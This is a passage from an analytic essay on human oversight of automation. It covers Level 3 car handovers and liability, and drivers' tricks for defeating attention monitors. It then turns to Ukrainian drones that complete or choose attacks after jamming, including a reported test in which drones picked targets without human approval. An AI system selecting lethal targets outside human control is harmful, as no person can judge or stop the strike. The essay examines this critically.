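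The worst case is a car that does not recognise that it has reached its limit. It issues no request to take over, and the driver may reasonably be reading. A Level 2 driver might have caught the same error, because Level 2 drivers have to watch the road. The United Nations text requires the car to recognise "all situations" in which it needs to hand over, and manufacturers must declare the types of situation, but they cannot declare any they have not thought of.

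For problems that the car cannot solve alone, the catch rate is roughly the share that the car recognises in time multiplied by the share of requests that drivers handle safely. If the car recognises 90% and drivers handle 95% of those safely, the catch rate is 85.5%. Better alarms and more alert drivers could raise it to at most 90%, the share that the car recognises. If the car recognised 99% and drivers still handled 95% of those safely, the catch rate would be about 94%.

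### Whether a car that can always stop is nearly Level 4

If a Level 3 car could always stop safely without help, the driver would no longer be needed for safety and would answer a request to take over only so that the journey could continue. Under J3016, the main difference between Level 4 and Level 3 is that a Level 4 feature can always reach a minimal risk condition by itself within its operating conditions. On this view, a manufacturer that makes its Level 3 fallback fully reliable has done much of the development needed for Level 4, at least on the same roads and at the same speeds.

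A Level 3 car may pull over by itself when there is a clear shoulder but still need the driver when there is none. SAE International's standard forbids calling such a car a "partial" Level 4, even if it can stop safely in most conditions. This is a sensible rule for labels, since a passenger needs to know whether it is safe to sleep, but it does not establish how much risk remains.

The labels are also less clear when a car stops in its own lane. If a Level 3 driver ignores a request to take over and the car stops where it is, the standard classes the stop as a last-resort "failure mitigation strategy", which is not part of the fallback. Under the same standard, a Level 4 car may stop in its path as its intended fallback, to reach its minimal risk condition. In both cases, safety depends on where the car stops and what is coming up behind it.

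A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 163 metres from 130 km/h. If a stationary car comes into view 150 metres ahead, perhaps around a bend or in heavy rain, the driver can easily avoid it at the lower speed but will hit it at the higher speed unless there is room to swerve.

The United Nations text reflects this difference by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during its stopping manoeuvre. The car should change lanes only when doing so reduces the risk. If there is no shoulder, or traffic blocks the way to it, the car may still stop in a live lane. Of the three systems on sale when Hua and colleagues reported in August 2025, Honda's could move to the outermost lane or the shoulder. The Mercedes-Benz and BMW versions that drove at up to 60 km/h stopped in their lane.

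Low speed does not remove all the danger. A traffic-jam system reaches its limit when the jam clears. If the driver does not respond, the car may stop in its lane just as the traffic around it speeds up.

A fallback that is good enough when a driver keeps its use rare may also be inadequate without a driver. Suppose a car makes 1,000 takeover requests and drivers answer 990 in time, so the car has to stop by itself ten times. If one such stop in 1,000 causes a crash, the expected number of crashes is 0.01. Without a driver, the car would stop by itself all 1,000 times, and the expected number would be one, a hundred times as many.

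But hurried drivers cause crashes too. If one answered request in 500 ended in a crash, the 990 takeovers would cause about two crashes, and letting the car stop every time would be safer. The case for keeping the driver therefore depends on how often takeovers and automatic stops each lead to crashes, but Hua and colleagues reported that little was known about the safety of Level 3 cars in real traffic. J3016 notes that designers of Level 4 cars may choose to prevent people from taking over during a fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash.

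A Level 4 car must also be able to stop after something in it breaks. SAE International's examples of how to do this are a backup power source and a spare computing module that takes over when the first one fails. A Level 3 car can rely on its driver instead, and the United Nations regulation allows for the possibility that the driving system may no longer meet its requirements after a severe failure. The driver may also feel a fault that the car does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A manufacturer that wants to remove the driver has to build a car that can detect such faults and steer itself to the side of the road.

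## The dispute over whether Level 3 cars should be sold

In the autumn of 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees outside the development team for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers drove onto the freeway, settled into a single lane and switched the software on. Google told them to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do this and knew they were on camera.

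The volunteers found their commutes less stressful and tiring, but they did not pay attention as they had promised. At 65 mph, one man turned around and searched the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), an account by the Google project that later became Waymo, attributes this to human nature. People trust a technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. Google considered features to keep drivers engaged, but decided to develop cars that need no driver, both because of the test and because it wanted to serve people who cannot drive.

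The volunteers had to watch constantly, as drivers must at Level 2 today, so the test bears only indirectly on Level 3, where the driver may look away. A supporter of Level 3 could argue from the test that people who are going to look away anyway are safer in a car designed for it. An opponent could reply that people who stop paying attention so quickly will be slow to take over when the car alerts them. Waymo doesn't report how many volunteers took part, how often they looked away or whether anyone failed to intervene when necessary. The test shows that a promise and a recording camera did not keep people watching, but not how much danger this caused.

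### Why Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Stellantis pulled back

Mercedes-Benz was the first company to sell a Level 3 system in the United States, with Drive Pilot in late 2023. The system worked only on certain freeways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), in daylight and good weather, and where the car could read the lane markings. Customers had to buy the hardware and pay $2,500 a year. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported in January 2026 that the company was pausing Drive Pilot. Tobias Mueller, a spokesman, said that Mercedes-Benz did not want to offer a system with little benefit for customers, and that a much more beneficial one would follow in two or three years.

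BMW came to a similar conclusion about its Personal Pilot L3, which it had introduced in 2024. The system cost €6,000 and drove at up to 60 km/h on motorways, which in practice meant traffic jams. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, BMW planned to drop it when it updated the 7 Series in April 2026. Drivers can no longer read their email on the way with the replacement, a Level 2 system, but it drives hands-free at up to 130 km/h and comes in a package that costs €1,450 on another BMW model.

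S&P Global reports that Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025, while the system was still in development, and cited high cost, the complexity of validating the system and limited consumer interest. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, though BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged.

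Mercedes-Benz has since worked on both supervised and more automated systems. It is launching supervised systems for private customers, including one for motorways that works at up to 130 km/h and requires the driver to be ready to take over at all times. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, expected the motorway system to reach Germany at the end of 2026 and the whole United States during 2027. WardsAuto reported that the company was also developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph) and testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

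### The companies still going ahead

Ford announced in January 2026 that it would introduce Level 3 on certain highways by 2028. S&P Global described it as an extra-cost option on a new electric platform, whose first model would be a pickup at about $30,000. In December, Ford said that this pickup, the Fathom, would launch in 2027 with a system that handles merges, interchanges and lane changes from on-ramp to off-ramp but still needs the driver to keep watch. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘The price is really the point’*, describes Ford's strategy as a bet on cheap, supervised automation sold one step at a time. Sammy Omari, who runs driver assistance at Ford, argued that the company's customers are older than buyers in China and slower to hand over control.

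General Motors (GM) plans to let drivers look away on highways from 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV. In October 2026 it promised to extend the system to its pickups and other large SUVs, without giving a date. A year earlier, Mobility Engineering Tech's *GM Announces SAE Level 3 Autonomy and SDV Technology* had presented the plan as Level 3. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, now rejects that label: "We are not developing L3 autonomy" (quoted from the website The Drive in Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Anderson argues that Level 3 makes the SAE levels look like a continuous spectrum, when there is a gap between systems that need a person ready to take over and systems that don't. GM intends to go straight to the second kind.

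Anderson is in effect arguing for a forced jump, but a system can still need a driver even if it isn't called Level 3. According to early reports, GM planned for people to take over for off-ramps. The system could still be Level 4 if the car can stop safely whenever nobody responds, and the test cars have backup steering, braking and power.

GM is also preparing for Level 3 gradually. Its new system builds on Super Cruise, which customers already use while supervising it. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said pre-production test cars had covered more than five million miles on American roads in eight months. Mercedes-Benz designed the sensors and computer of its supervised system so that a later Level 3 version would mainly need backup steering, braking and power. Carmakers can therefore improve the technology in small steps even if the driver's duty to watch the road ends all at once.

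Honda is harder to place. In January 2025 it planned to spread Level 3 around the world through its 0 Series electric cars and to become the first carmaker to allow eyes-off driving in all situations. It cancelled those cars in March 2026. Top Gear's *Oh no, Honda has cancelled its wedgy 0 Series electric cars* (2026) reports that the reasons were American tariffs and declining competitiveness in Asia, neither of which concerns handovers. Honda's newer plan, announced in May, is for driver assistance rather than Level 3, with a next-generation system due to launch in 2028 and to go into more than 15 models over five years.

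China is testing Level 3 cars. In December 2025 the industry ministry conditionally approved one model from Changan and one from Arcfox, a BAIC brand, for trials on selected roads in Chongqing and Beijing, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). Volkswagen started its own tests in Hefei in October 2026. It aims to put Level 3 in customers' cars in the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*. A mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers the interaction between car and driver, notices to users and remote assistance, among other subjects, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

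Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026) reports that Zheng Yali of SAE-China, an engineering society, called Level 3 the necessary route to selling self-driving passenger cars in large numbers. TechInsights' *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026) describes the first trials as low-speed driving in a single lane, and regards them as exercises that support later Level 4 development rather than as commercial launches. The trials could produce a safety record from an intermediate stage, which a forced jump past Level 3 would rule out. But a record of slow driving in one lane would be little evidence of how safely the cars change lanes at 130 km/h.

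### What the withdrawals prove

They show mainly that the first Level 3 products were not profitable. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed the industry and put the cost of developing a Level 3 highway system at up to $1.5 billion, roughly twice that of a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Push Toward ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability* reports that figure and the views of several sceptics. Paul Thomas, who runs the supplier Bosch's North American business, did not know whether Level 3 would ever make financial sense. John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo who sits on the board of the carmaker Rivian, said that companies and customers were finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze".

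Krafcik's objection is about value, and it might not apply to a cheaper or more capable system. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, saw a problem with the handover. The car must recognise that it needs a person, issue a warning and keep driving until the person takes over, which Smith said would take at least six seconds and probably much longer. Smith thought it made more sense to offer Level 4 cars that work in enough conditions to be useful. Smith based this argument on engineering and regulation and did not cite a record of accidents.

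Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Stellantis did not cite a crash during a handover among their reasons either. This is only weak evidence that handovers are safe, because companies have little incentive to volunteer such a reason. Few customers used Level 3 cars, and those who did used them mostly at low speed. Even 1,000 handovers without a crash would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate as high as about one in 330 handovers.

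The handover may have contributed to the commercial failure even if it caused no crashes. Above 60 km/h, a Level 3 car has to see further ahead and be able to change lanes while it stops for an unresponsive driver, which is expensive. A company can avoid much of this expense by limiting the system to low speeds, but then it works only in traffic jams, and few people will pay thousands of euros for that. The weak demand that companies describe is therefore partly a result of making the handover safe enough for the cars to be sold.

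The law also kept the market small. S&P Global found that only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had adopted into national law the United Nations standard that allows Level 3 at higher speeds. Supervised systems fall under a different United Nations regulation and face fewer obstacles. BMW can offer its new supervised system in 60 countries. In the United States, a company has to deal with each state separately. Level 3 might have sold better under more uniform rules, even with the same technology.

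Most companies that gave up on Level 3 chose Level 2 for private cars, rather than manual driving or full automation, and some are also working on robotaxis. In this respect, the withdrawals count against the view that cars have no workable middle between manual driving and full automation. News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028* reported in August 2026 that Toyota also plans an advanced Level 2 system for private cars. S&P Global expects such systems to grow much faster than Level 3 up to 2030.

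Still, people's willingness to buy a supervised car does not show that drivers catch its mistakes, and a company may have reasons to prefer Level 2 even if drivers miss them.

### How liability moves when the driver may look away

A Level 2 driver has a duty to watch, so after a crash the manufacturer can argue that the driver should have prevented it. The safety engineer Koopman notes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that people often presume the supervising driver is responsible. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away while the system is driving, which removes most of that argument. S&P Global states flatly that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, and gives this as a main reason companies kept the operating conditions so narrow.

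Liability in a particular crash may be less clear. The Claims Journal article cites analysts who say only that manufacturers are more likely to be liable, and a 2025 law journal article that found the division of responsibility murky. The difficult cases arise when the car hands control back to the driver. Suppose a car asks the driver to take over and hits something six seconds later, while the driver is still putting down a phone. The driver was allowed to look away and was still within the ten seconds that the United Nations regulation normally gives, so the manufacturer seems more likely to pay. If the driver had instead grabbed the wheel after three seconds and swerved into another car, the manufacturer could argue that a person was in control, and the driver could reply that the car had left no time to look.

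Liability can push a company towards Level 2 even where Level 3 would be safer. In an invented example, a driving system would cause 10 crashes per 100 million km with nobody watching, and a half-attentive driver would prevent three of them. Each crash costs $1 million, and the manufacturer pays a tenth of the damage at Level 2 and all of it at Level 3. The example ignores crashes caused by handovers.

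| How the company sells the system | Crashes per 100 million km | Manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 7 | $0.7 million |
| Level 3, same system | 10 | $10 million |
| Level 3, twice as safe | 5 | $5 million |
| Level 3, 15 times as safe | 0.67 | $0.67 million |

Road users are better off with Level 3 once the system is about one and a half times as safe as it was, but the manufacturer's legal costs stay higher than under Level 2 until the system is more than 14 times as safe. Between those two points, a company that looks only at its legal costs will keep a supervisor it no longer needs for safety. Catalini and colleagues worried that companies would drop useful overseers because others bear the damage, but here the same incentive leads a company to keep an unnecessary one.

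The extra price that customers pay for Level 3 would offset some of the cost. Level 2 also does not fully protect manufacturers from liability. Claims Journal reports that a judge upheld a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Making manufacturers pay for Level 3 crashes also gives the companies that design the systems a strong reason to make them safe.

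Koopman describes a further incentive, the "Level 2 loophole". Many American state laws on automated vehicles apply only to Level 3 and above. A company can avoid them by declaring that a person supervises the car, even if the car is capable enough to look like a robotaxi. Koopman wants regulators to cover such cars whatever label the manufacturer chooses.

### Whether cameras can keep Level 2 drivers watching

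Companies that sell supervised driving can answer Google's test by pointing out that modern systems can respond to inattention immediately. As far as Waymo's account shows, Google's cameras only recorded inattention during the drive. GM's Super Cruise allows only brief glances away from the road, and Albergotti (2025), in *GM takes self-driving competition to a new level*, notes that it tracks the driver's gaze and can disable itself. BMW's system asks the driver to confirm a lane change with a glance, which gives the driver an occasional task and puts a person in the loop for that one action.

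Koopman agrees that a safe Level 2 car needs good monitoring, but sets a demanding standard for it. The system should detect inattention, alert the driver and drive more cautiously until the driver is attentive again. If the driver still does not respond, it should stop the car somewhere safe. It also should not operate for a drunk driver, since some people appear to buy these cars to get home after a night out.

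Drivers have found ways around the monitoring. Some attach a device to the steering wheel to imitate the pressure of a hand. Others wear sunglasses that hide their eyes, or hold a phone above the wheel to seem to be looking at the road. Better cameras may defeat these tricks, but it is harder to detect a driver whose eyes are on the road and whose mind is elsewhere. Koopman, like Bainbridge, expects attention to get worse as the automation improves. He imagines a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs and then drives through the next, and he doubts that any supervisor would still be ready to brake. He estimates that a driver who has tuned out can take tens of seconds to understand the situation again.

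Koopman bases this argument on what researchers know about human attention and does not measure how well any particular camera works. By December 2026, Ford's customers had driven more than a billion miles hands-free with BlueCruise, the company's supervised system, in North America and 18 European countries. This total does not settle the matter either, because it does not show how often the system needed correcting or how often the driver was watching when it did. A count of the camera's alerts would not be enough, because a driver can learn to avoid triggering them without paying attention.

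A useful study would follow drivers for months, until the novelty had worn off, and compare the share of unexpected errors they catch with and without active monitoring. It would also have to count errors that caused no harm only by luck. Without that data, the billion miles are good evidence that drivers want supervised automation, but not that they supervise it.

Even an attentive driver could not correct some errors. Koopman lists sudden swerves, sudden hard acceleration and unexpected braking that happen too fast for an ordinary person to counter, and classes them as design defects for which nobody should blame the driver. In those moments a Level 2 car has passed the oversight threshold, just as a Level 3 car has when its driver is reading. Koopman also argues that a car that stops at most red lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second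 car knows to brake at every red light.

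## Jammed drones in Ukraine: which decisions pass to the machine

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video from its camera and steers it by radio, often crashing it into a target to detonate the explosives it carries. The pilot has to concentrate the whole time, so inattention is less of a problem than in self-driving cars. But even an alert pilot loses control of the drone once the enemy jams the radio.

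A jammer broadcasts powerful signals on the frequencies that a drone and its pilot use, drowning out the video, the commands or both. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect a circle of roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, so they cut the link in the last seconds of an attack. Larger equipment disrupts much wider areas. Hills, buildings and distance can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones.

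A drone that loses contact with its pilot drifts or falls unless software takes over some of the pilot's work. That work includes navigating, choosing a target and steering into it, and an army can automate one of these tasks without the others.

### Navigation, completion and target choice

| What passes to software | What a person has already decided | What the software settles alone |
|---|---|---|
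| Navigation | Where the drone should go | Its position and course |
| Completion | Which object to attack | How to follow that object and reach it |
| Target choice | The area, the time and perhaps the kind of target | Which object or person to attack, and when |

Ukraine's long-range drones show that an army can delegate navigation to a machine without delegating other decisions. The drones follow a planned route and work out where they are by comparing camera images with stored maps. One operator described a target more than 1,250 km away. The Lyutyi drone reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. When CSIS studied it, the drone flew parts of its route by itself, but a person still did most of the steering in the final approach.

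With short-range drones, the pilot often flies to the area, finds a target such as a truck on the screen and flips a switch. The software then follows the truck and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails after the pilot has flipped the switch. Ukrainians call this "last-mile navigation", although it includes the attack itself.

Letting software choose the target delegates much more. The software searches an area and attacks whatever matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses the term "autonomous weapon" only for systems that do this. The definition in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) includes landmines, because nobody decides whom they will kill, but excludes drones that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target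 that someone has already picked.

The line between completing an attack and choosing its target is less clear when software suggests the targets. Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. People validate them, but The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* raises the question of when validation stops being real because exhausted analysts approve whatever the software proposes. A pilot who confirms a highlighted shape in blurred video has formally chosen the target, but may have added little to the software's identification.

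### Where the 70 to 80 per cent comes from

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures come from interviews rather than a trial. The study drew on dozens of conversations with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the numbers. Some of them worked for companies, which have an interest in a high figure.

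A strike counted as a success if it landed within what operators call a "reasonable radius" of the target. A drone aimed at a tank would probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the explosion would destroy it. The study gives no rate for attacks on the wrong object or for harm to civilians, so its figures measure military effectiveness but not safety.

These figures also don't isolate the effect of jamming. Manual attacks also fail because of pilots' mistakes, bad weather, moving targets and a two- to three-second signal delay. CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50%. The improvement over them is 1.4-fold to 2.7-fold, compared with 3.5-fold to eightfold in the headline ranges, so part of the benefit comes from making up for skill that most pilots lack. Crews may also have used the two kinds of drone against different targets or under different amounts of jamming,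 and interviews can't correct for those differences.

Even so, a large improvement is plausible. Interviewees also said that an attack that used to take eight or nine drones often took only one or two, which roughly fits the success rates. The last-mile systems behind the improvement take over after the operator has confirmed the target, so the figures are evidence for letting software complete an attack, but not for letting it choose whom to attack.

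### When nobody can call off the attack

In an attack of this kind, the pilot is in the loop when choosing the target. While the link holds, the pilot can watch and make small corrections, and so is roughly on the loop. When the link fails, the pilot is out of the loop for the rest of the flight. This arrangement falls between manual and autonomous attack, but it protects people only as long as the pilot's choice of target remains a good one.

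The decision can quickly become wrong if a civilian walks up to the vehicle or soldiers try to surrender. Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones, and an ICRC spokesperson quoted in Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians* confirmed that nobody may attack a person who signals an intention to surrender. A pilot with working video might see raised hands and turn the drone away, but software that only follows a chosen object would not respond to them.

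Even with a working link, a pilot cannot call off an attack in its last few seconds. If the signal takes two to three seconds and the pilot needs two more to notice and react, a civilian who appears in the last four or five seconds is in danger whether the pilot or software completes the attack. The added danger from using software depends on how much earlier the last human decision comes. The table is based on the assumptions that the drone flies at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary target and that a civilian walks at 1.5 metres per second.

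| Last human decision | Time until impact | How far a civilian can walk |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot confirms a target 300 m away | 15 seconds | 23 m |
| Pilot confirms a target 1 km away | 50 seconds | 75 m |
| Pilot confirms a target 2 km away | 100 seconds | 150 m |
| Crew launches a drone that searches for half an hour | 30 minutes | 2.7 km |

According to CSIS, software recognised targets from an average of 1 km away in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. A longer range lets the pilot lock on well outside the jamming, but also lengthens the time in which nobody can intervene. The danger grows faster than that time, because the area from which someone on foot could reach the target grows with the square of the time. That area is about 11 times as large for a target 1 km away as for one 300 metres away.

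A moving target lengthens the wait and also changes its surroundings. If a truck 1 km ahead drives away at half the drone's speed, the drone needs 100 seconds to catch it. By then the truck has gone another kilometre, perhaps into a village that the pilot never looked at.

A defender of these drones could reply that armies have always used weapons that nobody can recall. A gunner cannot stop a shell in flight and may never have seen the target. If the army would otherwise have fired artillery, a drone whose pilot saw the target 15 seconds before impact is probably an improvement, although it lacks a safeguard that a piloted drone with a working link still has. This argument weakens as the time between the pilot's last view and impact grows. In the last row of the table, nobody has seen the target, so no human has made a judgement about it.

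Ukrainian military lawyers have asked for more caution than this practice allows. Two legal officers from the command of Ukraine's drone forces co-wrote *Guidelines & Key Issues* (2026) with two others for Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation that trains drone pilots in the laws of war. The guidelines are not orders, but they recommend that crews keep watching during an attack so that they can stop it if civilians are at risk. The pre-launch checklist includes switching on an emergency mode, such as returning to base or self-neutralisation, which is nearly the opposite of continuing an attack after losing contact.

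### The test near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer and chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center, described a test in which software chose the targets as well as completing the attacks. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) first reported his account on 10 June.

According to Kokhanovskyy, Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near the eastern Ukrainian towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that the drones flew several kilometres to a designated area and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they were to find and attack anything there without a person approving the targets.

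Nobody appears to have watched the killings. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that people later flew other drones over the area, found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. They may be right, but shells, mines or piloted drones could also have killed the soldiers, since this part of the front was heavily contested. The published accounts leave out what happened to each of the ten drones, how many targets they missed and whether they attacked anything they should not have.

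Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says the manufacturer "confirmed" the killings, but the manufacturer was the original source of the claim. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the claim, because he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step. But a developer is well placed to know about such a test, and admitting to one that may have broken his country's rules carries some risk.

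In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Gerald Mako analyses the report and writes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't. He points out that drones operating without a link may leave no video or operator's log, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether an attack was lawful. In late August, the United Nations and the Red Cross had still not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, according to Keaten's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). They evidently meant systems newer than landmines.

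Even the date of the test is uncertain. Mako puts it around mid-2024, which fits "two years ago". SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

According to DroneXL (2026), Ukraine's stated policy is that people make the final decision to use lethal force, while AI helps to recognise targets and steer. A Ukrainian commander who commented on the June report said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions. Reports differ on exactly what is banned. Mako describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, which, read literally, would outlaw the last-mile systems that Ukraine buys. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage, which fits better with what Ukrainian units do. It adds that, according to officials,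 the government was discussing with defence companies whether to loosen the rules. CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so whether a drone is permitted may depend on how officials interpret the ban.

### Whether jamming forced the machine to choose

If jamming affects only the area close to a target, software does not have to choose the target, because a pilot can confirm it from outside that area and let the drone finish the attack. The case for letting software choose is stronger when jamming cuts the link before anyone can see the target. Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert, gives this reason in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*. He explains that at long range the operator often cannot see the target, because of jamming or because it is out of radio range.

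The accounts differ on whether that happened near Chasiv Yar. Svitan describes the Terminator mode as software that starts when the drone loses contact. Mako reports that the drones cut the link themselves, and SOFX reports that they did so after reaching a chosen area. If Mako and SOFX are right, the crew planned to do without a pilot whether or not anyone jammed the drones. Even if Svitan is right and jamming triggered the mode, somebody had decided beforehand that a drone without contact should look for something to attack instead of turning back or shutting down.

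Ukraine also kept fighting without making such attacks routine. In 2024 it built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 with AI features, about one for every 200 built. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* described navigation, recognition and terminal guidance as increasingly common, but said that nobody had reliably combined them into a weapon that works alone. In October 2026, Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* reported that both armies were using more drones able to find, follow and destroy a target. Ukrainian soldiers said that people still decided whether to attack.

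Autonomy would still have several military advantages if jamming disappeared. One operator could attack several targets at once, which matters to an army short of soldiers. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less. Russia's Rubicon unit hunts drone operators, and The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its operators in a week. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said in RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* that he wanted operators to be able to work from any city in the country, with full autonomy to follow later. Piloting from a distant city would protect operators without letting software choose targets, but it would make the army more dependent on a working link.

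Competition between Russia and Ukraine adds to the pressure to hand decisions to machines. A Ukrainian official quoted by Cyber Daily argued that both armies had reached the limit of what more drones could gain them, and called for systems that identify targets by themselves. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026, names Russia's V2U as the drone closest to full autonomy. However, it contradicts itself by stating that nobody has fielded complete autonomy and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, so it is a poor basis for judging how far Ukraine is behind Russia.

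On this evidence, military advantage explains the reported test better than necessity does. Jamming often made piloted attacks fail and put some distant targets out of reach, but having a pilot choose the target and software complete the attack solved much of that problem. Letting software choose the target as well promised to save operators and reach further. These may be good reasons for a country fighting a larger army to delegate that choice, but the country could still refuse to do so.

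The test also did not establish that the advantage was real, because nobody knows how well the autonomous drones chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots, according to InternetUA. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop, apparently because Ukraine did not repeat it. That may be right, but Ukraine may equally have stopped for legal reasons or because the drones could attack its own troops.

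An army can study how well software chooses targets without letting it attack them. While the link works, pilots can choose the targets and the software can record what it would have struck. A Ukrainian drone officer interviewed by Euromaidan Press said that in trials at the front, drones with AI often missed things that human pilots could see. Such supervised trials suggest that target choice doesn't have to go from untested to unsupervised in one step. But these results cover only missed targets. An army would also need to know how often the software would have attacked civilians, wounded soldiers or its own side, and whether it does worse where jamming is heaviest. A record of strikes that the software completed successfully would not answer those questions, because a person had already chosen the target each time.

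### What else a commander can do about jamming

The most direct alternative is a link that is harder to jam. Early American drones that used fixed frequencies did badly in Ukraine, so manufacturers introduced links that switch frequency. In a demonstration CSIS describes, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone kept working against seven powerful jammers. It then found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back its position for a rocket strike, so people could still decide whether to fire. But better links cost more, which matters when an army uses hundreds of thousands of drones, and the enemy keeps improving its jammers.

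Some pilots control their drones through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. The drone unwinds the cable as it flies, so the pilot keeps the video and can still turn the drone away. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point mentions photographs of Ukrainian treetops littered with cable, which suggests that both armies consider the method worth using. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. Still, the wide use of these drones is strong evidence that jamming does not always take control away from the pilot.

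A drone that loses contact can also go back for instructions. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer, proposes in the same article that a reconnaissance drone should continue its search, then fly back towards the place where the link failed and report what it found. A person would then decide whether to attack. The target may have moved by then, and Svitan notes that one-way attack drones use nearly all their energy reaching the target, so they cannot return. The idea suits reusable drones and targets that stay in place for a while.

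If an army does let software choose targets, it can limit where and when the software does so. The ICRC argues that commanders must be able to judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. An invented example shows how much the area matters. Suppose the software detects 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a stretch of front with 20 military vehicles and two civilian ones, it would select an average of 18 military vehicles and 0.02 civilian ones, or about one wrong target in 900. On a road behind the front with two military vehicles and 200 civilian ones, it would select an average of 1.8 military vehicles and two civilian ones, so more than half its targets would be wrong. Time limits also help, because civilians may enter an area that was empty of them at launch.

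Geneva Call's guidelines would go further. They recommend autonomous drones only where the crew knows how many civilians are present, can keep watching and is technically able to intervene. A crew that has lost its link can neither watch nor intervene, and the guidelines advise that an autonomous drone should then switch to a safe mode. Supporters of autonomy, by contrast, treat jamming as the reason to let the drone continue.

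The remaining option is not to attack, or to wait for another chance. Suppose 100 drones lose contact after their pilots have chosen targets, and in two cases a civilian comes close to the target when a pilot with a working link could still have turned the drone away. Requiring every such drone to break off would prevent those two strikes, but also the other 98. Whether that is worth it depends on the targets. If they are guns shelling a town, breaking off may lead to more civilian deaths than it prevents. If they are parked supply trucks, the army can probably try again tomorrow.

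## Rules for weapons that operate without contact or with seconds to decide

Somebody has to decide in advance what a drone will do if it loses contact. The United States has had a written policy on this since November 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted that directive, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), was the first major update. The directive governs the American military's own conduct and does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

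### Who selected the target

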